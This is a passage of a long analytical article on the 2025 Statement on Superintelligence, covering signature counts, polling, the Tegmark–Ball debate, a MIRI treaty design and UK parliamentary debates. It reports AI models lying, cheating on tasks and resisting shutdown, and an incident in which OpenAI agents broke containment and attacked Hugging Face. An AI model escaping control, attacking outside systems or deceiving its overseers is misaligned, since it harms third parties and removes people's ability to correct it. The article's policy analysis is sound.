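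Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* reported that the institute accompanied the statement with comments from five people who had not signed it: Altman, Amodei, Musk, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. Their past warnings were useful to the campaign even though they had not backed it. Altman had written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

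Tegmark told reporters that he had written to the chief executives of all the major American developers without expecting them to sign. He said he sympathised with them, because each felt unable to slow down while the others kept going. His aim was to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government stepped in. This strategy depends little on whether the executives sign, since it is meant to put pressure on politicians.

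Few serving politicians signed either, at least in the United States. The newsletter mentions seven former members of Congress, from both parties, but no current ones. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, publicly urged developers and policymakers to consider the danger, but accounts differ on whether he signed. Castanet reported that "several British and European parliamentarians" did. These few went further than most of ControlAI's 125 UK supporters because they endorsed a prohibition. Most of the other political signatories risked little. Rice, Mullen and Robinson had left office, so nobody could ask them to vote on a bill.

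### Counting the signatures

The total rose so fast on the first day that news reports published within hours of each other gave very different numbers.

| Date | Signatures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2025, at the announcement | More than 700 | Launch coverage |
| 22 October | More than 1,000 | Fortune |
| 22 October or soon after | More than 1,300 | Gizmodo |
| 22 October or soon after | More than 2,000 | The Daily Beast |
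| 22 October, 6:10 p.m. | More than 15,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| Within days | More than 29,000 | Turning Point USA |
| Late October | More than 50,000 | Center for AI Safety |
| End of October | Almost 65,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| February 2026 | 134,015 | Future of Life Institute, list of open letters |
| June 2026 | 134,015 | Future of Life Institute, list of open letters |
| 26 July 2026 | 71,390 | Future of Life Institute, statement's own site |

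The early figures mostly count names the institute collected itself, and the later ones consist almost entirely of members of the public. Prominent signatories probably number in the hundreds or low thousands, so it would be wrong to write that 70,000 experts want a ban.

The public could sign on the statement's own site or through a petition run by Ekō, an online campaigning group, which contributed 5,000 of the 71,390 signatures. On launch day, plex guessed in a forum post, *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), that Ekō checked signatures less strictly than the statement's own site did. Excluding all of Ekō's signatures would reduce the total by only 7%.

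A bigger problem is that the institute has published two totals, one nearly double the other. It may have deleted entries that failed its checks, or the larger figure may include petitions that the smaller one leaves out. The lower figure is safer to quote because it comes from the statement's own site, with a note on what it includes. If it is correct, the statement gained about 65,000 signatures in its first ten days and about 6,400 in the following nine months. If the higher figure is correct, the total doubled over the winter and then did not change between February and June. Either way, few people seem to have been signing by the spring of 2026. The statement still has at least twice as many names as the pause letter.

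### The prohibition reused in March 2026

On 4 March 2026 a coalition that included the institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). It repeats the prohibition and its two conditions, except that "will" becomes "can". The prohibition is now one of many demands, which include off-switches on powerful systems, a ban on AI that can replicate itself or resist shutdown, and independent oversight. According to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the coalition also wants labels on AI-generated output and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

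The statement's best-known signatories were individuals, but the declaration also has the support of organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Progressive Democrats of America and ControlAI. Unions are more useful allies than individual actors because they have members, staff and friends in legislatures. It is less clear how much they care about superintelligence in particular, since a union could endorse the declaration for what it says about work or children and merely accept the prohibition.

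The same doubt applies to members of the public who sign it. People can read the prohibition in the declaration on *Say No To Reckless AI*, a sign-up page from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, but the short pledge next to the form is about dignity, creativity, work and holding powerful companies to account, and doesn't mention superintelligence. Signatures collected there are therefore weak evidence of support for a ban.

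### The launch poll

Together with the statement, the institute released a public opinion survey, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm polled 2,000 American adults by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It weighted the sample to match the national population and reports a margin of error of 2.2 points.

Few people have a settled opinion on superintelligence, so Bryson Gillette described it to respondents first. They read about "superhuman AI", which would far exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, and "expert-level AI", which would match skilled professionals. They also read that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. Respondents then rated a list of reasons for and against development. The most popular reason to build superhuman AI was solving all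 major scientific challenges (67%), and the most popular reasons not to were human extinction and loss of control (66% each).

Their overall positions were as follows. Bryson Gillette gives the total share of opponents and the share who said "never", and the figure for conditional support of superhuman AI is the first minus the second.

| How should companies develop it? | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
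|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only once they have confirmed it is controllable and safe | 40% | 34% |
| "Ambiguous" (the pollster's label) | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

Adding the first two rows for superhuman AI gives the 64% that the institute put in its headlines. In the press release, Hardin says these people want no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Nearly half of them, however, said that nobody should ever build it. This group would presumably prefer the institute's conditional prohibition to none, but only 34% of all respondents chose something like the condition. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's own summary of the poll, is more careful and mentions both groups.

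Tegmark went much further, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He counted everyone except the 5% who wanted companies to develop the technology as quickly as possible. That 95% includes the 11% who were content with normal business processes, the 16% whom the pollster called ambiguous, and people who weren't sure. Hardin's claim that only 5% support the status quo has the same flaw, because "normal business processes" reasonably describes the status quo.

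The institute also reports that people who knew more about AI were more opposed. Among those with high scores on a quiz about current AI abilities, 72% were against developing superhuman AI under present conditions, compared with 49% of those with low scores. However, the quiz awarded points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who believe those things are likely to be more worried, so the score partly measures worry. The pattern reversed when Bryson Gillette asked people to rate their own knowledge. Of those who favoured development, 36% claimed advanced or expert knowledge, while 55% of opponents said they had little or none. People who claim expertise may overestimate their knowledge, and many supporters of development work in tech.

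### How the wording changes the answer

In the same survey, Bryson Gillette asked about several approaches to advanced AI separately, so respondents could support more than one. Slow, heavily regulated development got 73% support, and about as many people wanted AI regulated like medicines, with extensive testing before release. An immediate pause until developers had proved safety got 64%, which is a separate result from the other 64% figure. Regulating AI like ordinary software was also among the three most popular approaches, although it would be far looser than regulating it like medicines.

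Some respondents seem to have agreed with nearly every proposal. Among those with low quiz scores, an immediate pause was the second most popular approach, yet 39% of them also supported unrestricted development. Among people who work in AI, support for unrestricted development reached 52%. The headline figure was only 5% because that question made respondents choose "as quickly as possible" over the alternatives, while the larger shares only had to say yes to one proposal. Support for regulation is therefore likely to be higher when a poll asks about it on its own than when respondents must choose between approaches.

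Independent pollsters mostly ask about AI in general, and opinion then looks much less one-sided. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults from 7 to 16 October 2025, starting two days after Bryson Gillette finished polling. Respondents saw both risks and benefits, and there was little polarisation by party. This doesn't contradict the launch poll, since someone can like using a chatbot and still fear a machine that outthinks everyone.

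A national poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), released on 30 March, found more concern than excitement about AI, low trust in it, and a slight majority who thought it was developing faster than they had expected. The concern extended to jobs, politics, military use and data centres. These attitudes favour the campaigns, but none of the headline findings is about prohibiting superintelligence. People who are angry about a data centre or worried about their jobs might be satisfied by laws that leave superintelligence legal.

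Answers to questions about extinction are just as sensitive to wording. In a March 2025 YouGov poll that the institute cites, 37% of American adults were concerned that AI could end the human race. YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo in October 2025, and Android Central reported that most of them thought AI might one day destroy humanity. Seven months of alarming news may explain part of the gap, but agreeing that something may happen one day also requires less conviction than being concerned about it now. The 66% in the launch poll agreed that extinction would be a good reason not to build superhuman AI, which a person can believe while thinking extinction very unlikely.

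In Britain, the best-known figures on a ban come from a poll that YouGov ran for ControlAI in January 2025, before the institute's statement. According to TIME, 87% of British adults supported a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, and 60% supported outlawing AI smarter than humans. A campaign group paid for the poll, so the levels of support should be treated with some caution. The 27-point gap is more informative because the same people answered both questions, so at least a quarter of them supported the safety law but not the ban.

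### Agreement and how much voters care

Politicians need to know whether voters care about an issue enough to change their vote, and the polls for the campaigns provide little evidence of this. Bryson Gillette's published results contain nothing on how people rank AI against prices, healthcare or immigration. The institute's newsletter cites a survey in which nearly 70% of American voters, Republicans included, thought oversight of AI companies was extremely or very important, but respondents can call many issues very important when a pollster asks about each one separately. The figures that The News International reported with the March 2026 declaration have a similar weakness, because respondents give up nothing by preferring control in a survey. Americans preferred human control to speed by eight to one, and 72% of voters wanted companies to be legally responsible for harm.

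Much of the opposition in the launch poll appears to be shallow. Only about half of respondents had thought with any frequency about AI's long-term effects. Of those who opposed superhuman AI under present conditions, 27% had never used an AI tool. Opponents of expert-level AI were also more likely than other adults to seek no information about the subject. Their opinion still counts, and they could become more engaged if AI took their job or a politician they trusted took up the cause. But for now, an MP or a member of Congress who ignores them is unlikely to hear complaints from them.

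The signature count also suggests that the campaign is far from having mobilised the majority it claims. The United States has roughly 265 million adults, so 64% of them is about 170 million people. Even the institute's higher total, which counts signatories from any country, is less than a thousandth of that. Most Americans will never have heard of the statement, so the count isn't a fair measure of how many would sign if asked. The midterm elections of November 2026 are a harder test of the campaign's ability to mobilise supporters than any petition.

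Many voters also doubt that a ban would work. In the launch poll, 67% expected someone to develop superhuman AI, and 23% expected government action or technical limits to prevent it. Some supporters of a prohibition must therefore think they won't get one, so they have little reason to vote for a candidate who promises it.

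## The argument over demanding a ban

Supporters of a ban argue first that nobody knows how to control a machine far more capable than people. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, point to failures on easier problems. Users can still trick today's models into giving answers their developers tried to block, and the models sometimes lie or cheat on tasks despite training meant to prevent it. The researchers expect much harder problems to appear only once systems are so capable that people couldn't recover from a mistake.

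Campaigners also think that the usual way of regulating technology is too slow for superintelligence. Countries required seat belts and speed limits only after many people had died in car crashes. Tegmark considers this a good method for most inventions, but not for one where humanity might not survive the first mistake. He says this is also why people aren't allowed to buy hydrogen bombs, even if they promise to be careful. Miotti adds that slowing down would not reduce the threat of extinction, because companies would still be working towards a system that no human can control.

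A clear demand is also politically useful. Legislators who privately worry about superintelligence may keep quiet for fear of looking eccentric, and a public list of admirals and Nobel laureates who share that worry makes it easier for them to speak. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the October 2025 statement, defended it on these grounds in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He thinks people can establish that they oppose a rush to superintelligence before they agree on a law.

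The statement's best-known critic is Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who played a large part in writing President Trump's AI Action Plan. He called the statement silly and counterproductive, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed. In November 2025 the podcaster Liron Shapira hosted the debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, which remains the fullest exchange between the two sides.

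### Defining superintelligence in law

Ball asked his listeners to imagine a system that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, speeds up many sciences, including AI research, and is better than any human at coding and legal reasoning. He expects such a system by about 2030 and doesn't think it would threaten to take over the world, but a law against superintelligence might well cover it. He predicted that legislators would end up drawing the line at a version number, allowing GPT-6 but banning GPT-7 as too scary.

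Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. Legislators could list the harms they won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and require developers to show independent experts that a system won't cause them. He compared this with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which didn't need a specific ban on medicines that cause babies to be born without limbs. He cited thalidomide, which he wrongly said had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. It harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide and very few in the United States, because the FDA had refused to approve it. The correct history supports his argument more strongly than his version did.

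Ball pointed out that Tegmark was now describing a licensing system, and remarked at the end of the debate that Tegmark had spent little time defending the ban itself. That criticism is fair, because under a licensing system a company that satisfied the experts could build superintelligence even if the public hated the idea. Signatories who object to superintelligence on principle would not get what they signed for. Tegmark's other defence is stronger. He said the statement was deliberately vague. People agreed that the law should ban child pornography before anyone had settled its definition, he argued, and experts worked out the details once the political will existed. thezvi reports that Tegmark made the same argument about child labour. So Ball is right that the statement's wording would make a bad statute, but the institute never offered it as one. The UK bill of September 2026 did need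 a legal definition, and its drafters chose a test based on harm.

Ball doubts that licensing would work either. He said aviation regulators check that a plane's turbine blades and other parts meet known standards, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that it will never crash, and a general-purpose AI has no equivalent set of parts. He also expects other interests to capture the regulator. A body created to prevent extinction would soon hear from unions and professions that fear for their jobs, and it might block a socially beneficial model because it would put people out of work. Tegmark agreed that the signatories had very different worries. He said he would happily start with a single light requirement, a quantitative case that a new system won't overthrow the US government. The two were closer on this narrow question than the debate's title suggests. Ball said it wouldn't concern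 him much if the Supreme Court voted publicly on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, although he wouldn't support such a law.

### A design for a prohibition

Scher and colleagues avoid the problem of definition in a different way, by restricting the computing power developers need to build superintelligence. Their proposed treaty would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the treaty would allow. ControlAI's proposals for Britain would require only a licence at 10^25, ten times the level at which the MIRI researchers would ban training.

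Governments would enforce the limits by tracking chips. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers, so inspectors could follow new ones from the factory. Intelligence agencies and police would look for those already in use. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

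The treaty would also restrict research, which the researchers admit is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, too little to require even monitoring. A single advance can also cut the requirement suddenly, as the transformer, the design behind most current language models, did by about sevenfold. The treaty would therefore forbid work on better general-purpose methods but allow work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of people have the skills to break this rule, and governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

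Under the researchers' proposal, countries that ignored the treaty would face export controls, then sanctions, and eventually other, unspecified measures to disrupt their projects. The researchers propose to start with transparency and confidence-building measures and work up to the full treaty, as states have often done in arms control. They concede that the political will for it doesn't exist, and that the plan would be less effective if AI came to need less computation before governments adopted it.

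This proposal is far more definite than the October 2025 statement, and its limits would restrict much more than superintelligence. The researchers chose cautious limits because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system. Under these limits, companies could not train new general-purpose models even at the scale of some that the public already uses.

### Whether the ban would ever end

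Ball told the statement's defenders he would have stayed silent if it had simply said nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the conditions for lifting the ban. He thought researchers could find out whether a superintelligence is safe only by building at least large parts of one and studying it under constraints, so a ban would prevent them from producing the evidence that could justify lifting it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised because he had assumed the conditions were there to win over people like Ball.

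*Debating Superintelligence*, from the debate-teaching site DebateUS, concludes that the statement amounts to a permanent ban, which only people willing to overlook the unmet conditions could lift. Tegmark's comparison with nuclear power partly answers this. Before a company builds a reactor, it must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. Engineers can make that calculation in advance because they understand reactors, but nothing comparable exists for AI. Tegmark and three students at MIT tried to estimate how often people would lose control under a popular plan in which AI systems help to supervise more capable ones, and found a failure rate of 92% in their most optimistic scenario. That number depends heavily on assumptions about systems nobody has built, so it is better evidence of how far the science has to go than of the actual odds.

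Scher and colleagues make the conditions more specific. A treaty might end once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving the problems they set themselves and had agreed on methods that work for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. Research would continue in the meantime because existing models would remain available to study, but Ball could reasonably reply that lessons from weaker systems may not carry over to superintelligence.

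Given current knowledge, the ban would have no foreseeable end. That should trouble signatories such as Bengio more than those who reject superintelligence on principle. A legislature could still repeal the ban before the conditions for lifting it were met.

### Power and enforcement

Ball's own fear is a tyranny in which a small elite controls the decisive technology, a protected middle class lives off legal privileges, and everyone else has little say in their own lives. He thinks licensing would make that outcome more likely, because a ban that allowed only an approved group to do the dangerous research would give that group a monopoly or turn it into a "global governmental cartel".

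The MIRI treaty shows that Ball's worry is realistic. The United States and China would control its executive council, inspectors would have continuous access to data centres, and officials would question scientists about their work. One suggested condition for lifting the restrictions is a globally monitored AI project, which sounds a lot like the cartel he predicted. The researchers accept that a government could abuse these powers, but they think the present course is worse, because one to ten people might control a superintelligence built by a private company. A team at OpenAI that studies this problem regards concentrated power as the most serious long-run category of risk from AI, partly because AI might one day let rulers enforce their will without the soldiers and police they have always needed.

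Miotti says an international ban wouldn't require a global regulator. He wants a coalition of strong countries to outlaw superintelligence at home and deter other countries from building it. This would spread the power among several governments, though each would still have to monitor its own data centres, and deterrence ultimately means threatening other countries. thezvi complains that Ball and Krishnan recognise only two possibilities, building superintelligence as soon as it is feasible or submitting to an unchecked world body. He is right that there are others, since governments ban plenty of dangerous things without a world body. But superintelligence would be harder to police than most of them, because one hidden project could defeat the purpose of the ban. The more computation such a project needs, the less intrusive the monitoring can be, which is an argument for acting early if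 governments are going to act at all.

### Rivals, above all China

Three days after the October 2025 launch, Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) called the proposed ban "well-intentioned but ultimately futile". The usual reason given for this view is that China would keep pursuing superintelligence. Ball didn't rest his case on this, but he did say that a country would lose a great deal by slowing down while others didn't. Some signatories share this concern. One of them, Nathan Labenz, who republished the debate on his podcast as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, concedes that a unilateral ban carries competitive risks "that aren't easily hand-waved away".

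Tegmark answers that there are two races. In one, countries compete for economic and military advantage, which they can win with AI tools they control. The other, which he calls a "suicide race", is to build something uncontrollable, and he doubts that the Chinese Communist Party would let a company join it. His evidence is weak because it relies on Elon Musk's account of telling Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence would end up running China in their place. Tegmark says that China rolled out its first AI regulations within a month, but China already had rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. However, Labenz notes that the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, signed the October statement, which shows at least some concern inside the Chinese industry.

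No serious design for a ban relies on America acting alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that even a halt by both countries would fail within perhaps a couple of years unless they enforced it on everyone else. Their treaty therefore gives China equal standing, which means America would give up its lead. Miotti would instead use the West's leverage over chips to verify agreements. Beijing may see that as another attempt to hold China back. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei proposed a milder slowdown in September 2026, the state-run Global Times condemned it as a plan to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony".

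The objection that China could still build superintelligence is decisive against a ban in one country meant to prevent it everywhere. It is weaker against a national ban meant as a step towards a treaty, but no government has yet shown that it could get China to agree to terms the United States would also accept.

### Benefits and the size of the risk

Campaigners say people can have most of the benefits of AI without superintelligence. Tegmark's favourite examples are AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and self-driving cars, which he thinks could soon save more than a million lives a year. If safe superintelligence is possible in 20 years, he would rather wait for it than rush to build it in three.

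If general AI systems turned out to be much better at medicine than specialised ones, people would die during that wait who would have lived with a faster cure, and no tool already on the market could make up for that. The loss would be small if superintelligence were defined as only those systems that beat all humans at nearly everything. It would be much larger under the MIRI limits, because they rule out Ball's brilliant mathematician as well as anything that might take over the world. thezvi notes that critics who don't expect superintelligence for many years have little reason to fear a ban based on the narrow definition, since it wouldn't affect anything companies are about to build. They could still fear that legislators would choose broad limits to be safe.

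How much harm from a ban is acceptable depends on the size of the risk, which is where Ball and Tegmark differ most. Shapira asked each of them for the probability of catastrophe if governments did little more than they had already done. Tegmark put the chance that people would lose control at over 90%. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%, but he later wrote that he had made the figure up on the spot because he doesn't consider the concept serious. Neither number is strong evidence by itself. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, on the order of extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

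Ball argues that societies adapt, and that someone shown today's image and text generators five years earlier would have wrongly predicted the end of elections and software jobs. He also notes that technologies have always helped to improve themselves, as when people used iron tools to make better iron, and none has escaped human control. Tegmark agrees about the past but says that humans have always been part of the loop and set its speed, and that they would no longer do so if AI systems did the research themselves.

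Ball also suspected that no leading company would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. An incident after the debate made this less reassuring. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to and OpenAI had not decided to release anything dangerous. The attack shows that a company's good intentions about release are not enough, which is a reason for rules on what companies do internally, whether or not those rules include a ban. It doesn't show that AI can cause extinction, since the damage was small and nobody was hurt.

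### Asking for less

People who take the danger seriously also disagree about whether to demand a ban. Some fear that doing so closes off other options and makes moderate proposals look extreme by association. They cite the 2023 pause letter as a warning. thezvi welcomed the letter at first, though he thought it too flawed to sign, and now thinks he was wrong to welcome it. He thinks it weakened the effect of the one-sentence extinction statement two months later, and that opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who raises the risks, assuming they must have wanted a pause in 2023. Ball has similarly warned that AI safety could become a partisan issue. He prefers practical, incremental work, such as requiring companies that synthesise DNA to screen orders for dangerous pathogens.

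Anthropic's lobbying is the clearest example of the incremental approach. Its policy framework, as The Decoder describes it, would have developers of the most powerful models publish safety plans, issue a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. In September 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, defended the draft in a statement quoted by thezvi. He said that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't also limit what states can do, and that a bill has to address their concerns to advance.

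For thezvi, this was compromising too soon. He argued that a lobbyist who opens with a compromise will be bargained down from there, and that public alarm was making stronger laws possible. He objected in particular to thresholds borrowed from California law, which he thought the Hugging Face attack would not have met because it caused neither $1 billion in damage nor 50 deaths. In partial answer, Cimino pointed out that the draft also requires developers to report a model that breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, and lets a court halt a dangerous model that a company uses only internally. The government would still have to persuade a judge before it could block a model, whereas thezvi wants it to be able to block the model first and make its case afterwards.

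Thezvi partly agrees with both sides of the dispute. He regrets the 2023 pause letter but signed the 2025 statement, and he rejects the argument that people who expect a catastrophe should keep quiet to avoid provoking powerful opponents. His position is consistent if the problem with the letter was that it demanded an immediate halt to ordinary AI development, which the 2025 statement does not do.

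The best argument for demanding a ban comes from Britain, where a more modest demand produced no bill. Labour promised binding regulation, and more than 100 parliamentarians went on to support it, but ministers committed to growth did not introduce legislation. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer who had served as a minister under Blair, Brown and Starmer, wanted Britain to go further and lead negotiations for an international moratorium. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, published during the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he complained that countries were competing desperately for AI companies' investment. He cited as precedents the nuclear arms treaty of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of countries have ratified, and pointed out that Britain had also set early standards for in vitro fertilisation.

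Hunt also tried to reassure ministers that they could regulate the most powerful models without sacrificing growth. His comparison with chemical weapons is less reassuring than he suggests, because few companies expected to make large profits from nerve gas. But his article shows that a politician can ask for both a moratorium and targeted regulation. There is little evidence so far that campaigners lose access by asking for a ban. ControlAI got a meeting with the Prime Minister's office while it was offering MPs a bill that would outlaw superintelligence. It is impossible to know whether ministers would have done more for a group with milder aims.

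### Pacing

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI developers published a rival demand, a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324 names, among them Amodei, his Anthropic colleague Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Company leaders who had not signed the October 2025 statement signed this one.

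The signatories were agreeing to much less. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research done increasingly by AI. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi observes that they wanted governments to prepare a way of slowing down but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that recent clashes with regulators might explain it. Export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials' concerns had delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The letter put on record a problem that executives had mostly described in private. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), many in the industry now thought a slowdown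 might soon be necessary, but no company could risk slowing down alone.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further in September and called for a slowdown, because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what more capable misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under his plan, Anthropic would immediately let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Those governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

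Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models are good enough to learn from, so he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Companies would keep training models during that time. Altman also promised to admit outside evaluators. Musk endorsed the essay too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public instead. Withholding capabilities from the public would do little about an accident inside a laboratory.

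According to Alberto, some readers saw a marketing ploy before Anthropic's planned stock market flotation, and others thought pacing AI development was nowhere near enough. The commercial suspicion is reasonable, since limits on pace favor companies that are already ahead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* noted that Amodei wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China, so that China wouldn't overtake the United States during a slowdown. Trump rejected a slowdown, but at the end of September his White House published a voluntary accord. By Amodei's account, it recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators, so the companies gained support for the part of the plan that doesn't slow development.

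Miotti's answer that pacing "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat" is too strong, because the threat would shrink if researchers used the extra time to make real progress on alignment. The MIRI researchers want a halt lasting as long as necessary, but even they say that about five years might reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be enough. Miotti's criticism applies better to what would happen if the time ran out before researchers made that progress. The September plan does not commit companies to stop at that point, and a timetable that depends on agreement among competitors could easily slip.

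In November Amodei responded to the demand for a halt with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this, which leaves the decision with the company. But he also proposed legislation with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and legal "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would develop their successors without people. ControlAI's proposals would prohibit automated AI research for much the same reason. A legislator could vote for such a limit without deciding whether its purpose is to let companies reach very powerful AI safely, as Amodei wants, or to keep anyone from building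 superintelligence, as Miotti wants.

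## What signatories did in Parliament, December 2025 to summer 2026

On 10 December 2025, a day after the press reported that more than 100 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement, MPs debated AI safety for 90 minutes. By the end of July 2026, peers had held two debates on superintelligence and questioned ministers about it several times, and twelve MPs had tried to add an emergency shutdown power to a government bill. Signatories could do more than sign by making a speech or sponsoring a proposal, but neither House held a recorded vote on any of this, so none of them had to choose between the campaign and their party.

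### The Commons debate of December 2025

Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley, opened the debate in Westminster Hall, a second chamber where MPs can discuss a subject but not vote on it. ControlAI can't take much credit for his involvement, since he thanked two people from PauseAI, a separate campaign group, for helping him prepare, and ControlAI's public list in May 2026 included no MP elected as an independent. ControlAI's staff watched from the public gallery. Mohamed asked for a cross-party AI bill and suggested a select committee devoted to AI, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes Hansard, the official record.

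Twelve backbenchers followed him, with three minutes each. Most talked about harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes, scams, chatbots giving dangerous advice to children, and the pirating of novels to train models. One Labour MP said he had just shut down an AI copy of himself because reading its conversations made more work for him.

Only Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru asked for a ban. He cited Hinton and Bengio's call for a prohibition until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, said a ban would have to include the United States and China, and challenged ministers to bring the two countries together at another safety summit. His speech went further than the ControlAI text he had signed. Anneliese Dodds, another signatory, stayed closer to what she had signed. She wanted a timetable for an AI bill and asked whether it would make developers evaluate frontier models before releasing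 them.

Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister, told her that "the Government do not speculate on legislation". He promised to keep Parliament informed about the timing of any consultation. He also defended regulating most AI at the point of use, meaning that existing regulators apply existing laws to it in areas such as hiring and lending. He answered Lake by listing the international bodies where Britain was discussing AI security, and did not mention a prohibition.

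The Conservative spokesman, Ben Spencer, criticised Labour for repeatedly delaying the binding regulation promised in its manifesto. He did not support a treaty either, so Lake had the backing of neither front bench. Spencer thought it "naive at best and dangerous at worst" to expect hostile states to follow international protocols on AI.

### Two debates in the Lords

ControlAI had a more direct influence in the House of Lords, where it helped the peers who introduced the two debates. Both debates were questions for short debate, a format in which peers make brief speeches, a minister replies and nobody votes.

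Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, moved the first on 8 January 2026. He began with a warning by the head of MI5 about AI systems that may evade human control, and thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech. In the record published by Parallel Parliament (2026), he called on the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. All three demands go beyond ControlAI's UK statement.

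Several speeches resembled ControlAI's briefings. Baroness Foster, a signatory, explained that developers grow modern AI systems instead of building them piece by piece, which is the main point of the standard briefing. Baroness Cass said she could skip some of her quotations because other peers had already used them. This overlap makes the number of speeches a weaker sign of independent concern. It doesn't mean that the speakers were insincere, since politicians often borrow from campaigners they agree with.

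Lord Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister, urged the government to join the many parliamentarians, including some in the room, who had "called for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". He probably meant ControlAI's supporters, but they had not signed a demand for one. Goldsmith also wondered whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms like those in nuclear power plants, an idea MPs took up two months later.

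Baroness Bennett, a Green peer, said there was a great deal of hype about human-level AI. She warned instead that people would trust AI for jobs such as flood warning when the electricity, connections or data it relies on could fail. Baroness Kidron, an independent crossbencher, was more worried that Britain would come to depend on American companies whose systems it could not inspect or stop using.

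On 29 January Lord Hunt asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium, and the following month he published an article on the subject. He too thanked ControlAI. His best example was Baroness Warnock's committee on embryo research, which proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos after 14 days. At the time, nobody could keep an embryo alive for more than two days. Hunt wanted Britain to set a rule for superintelligence in the same way, before the technology existed.

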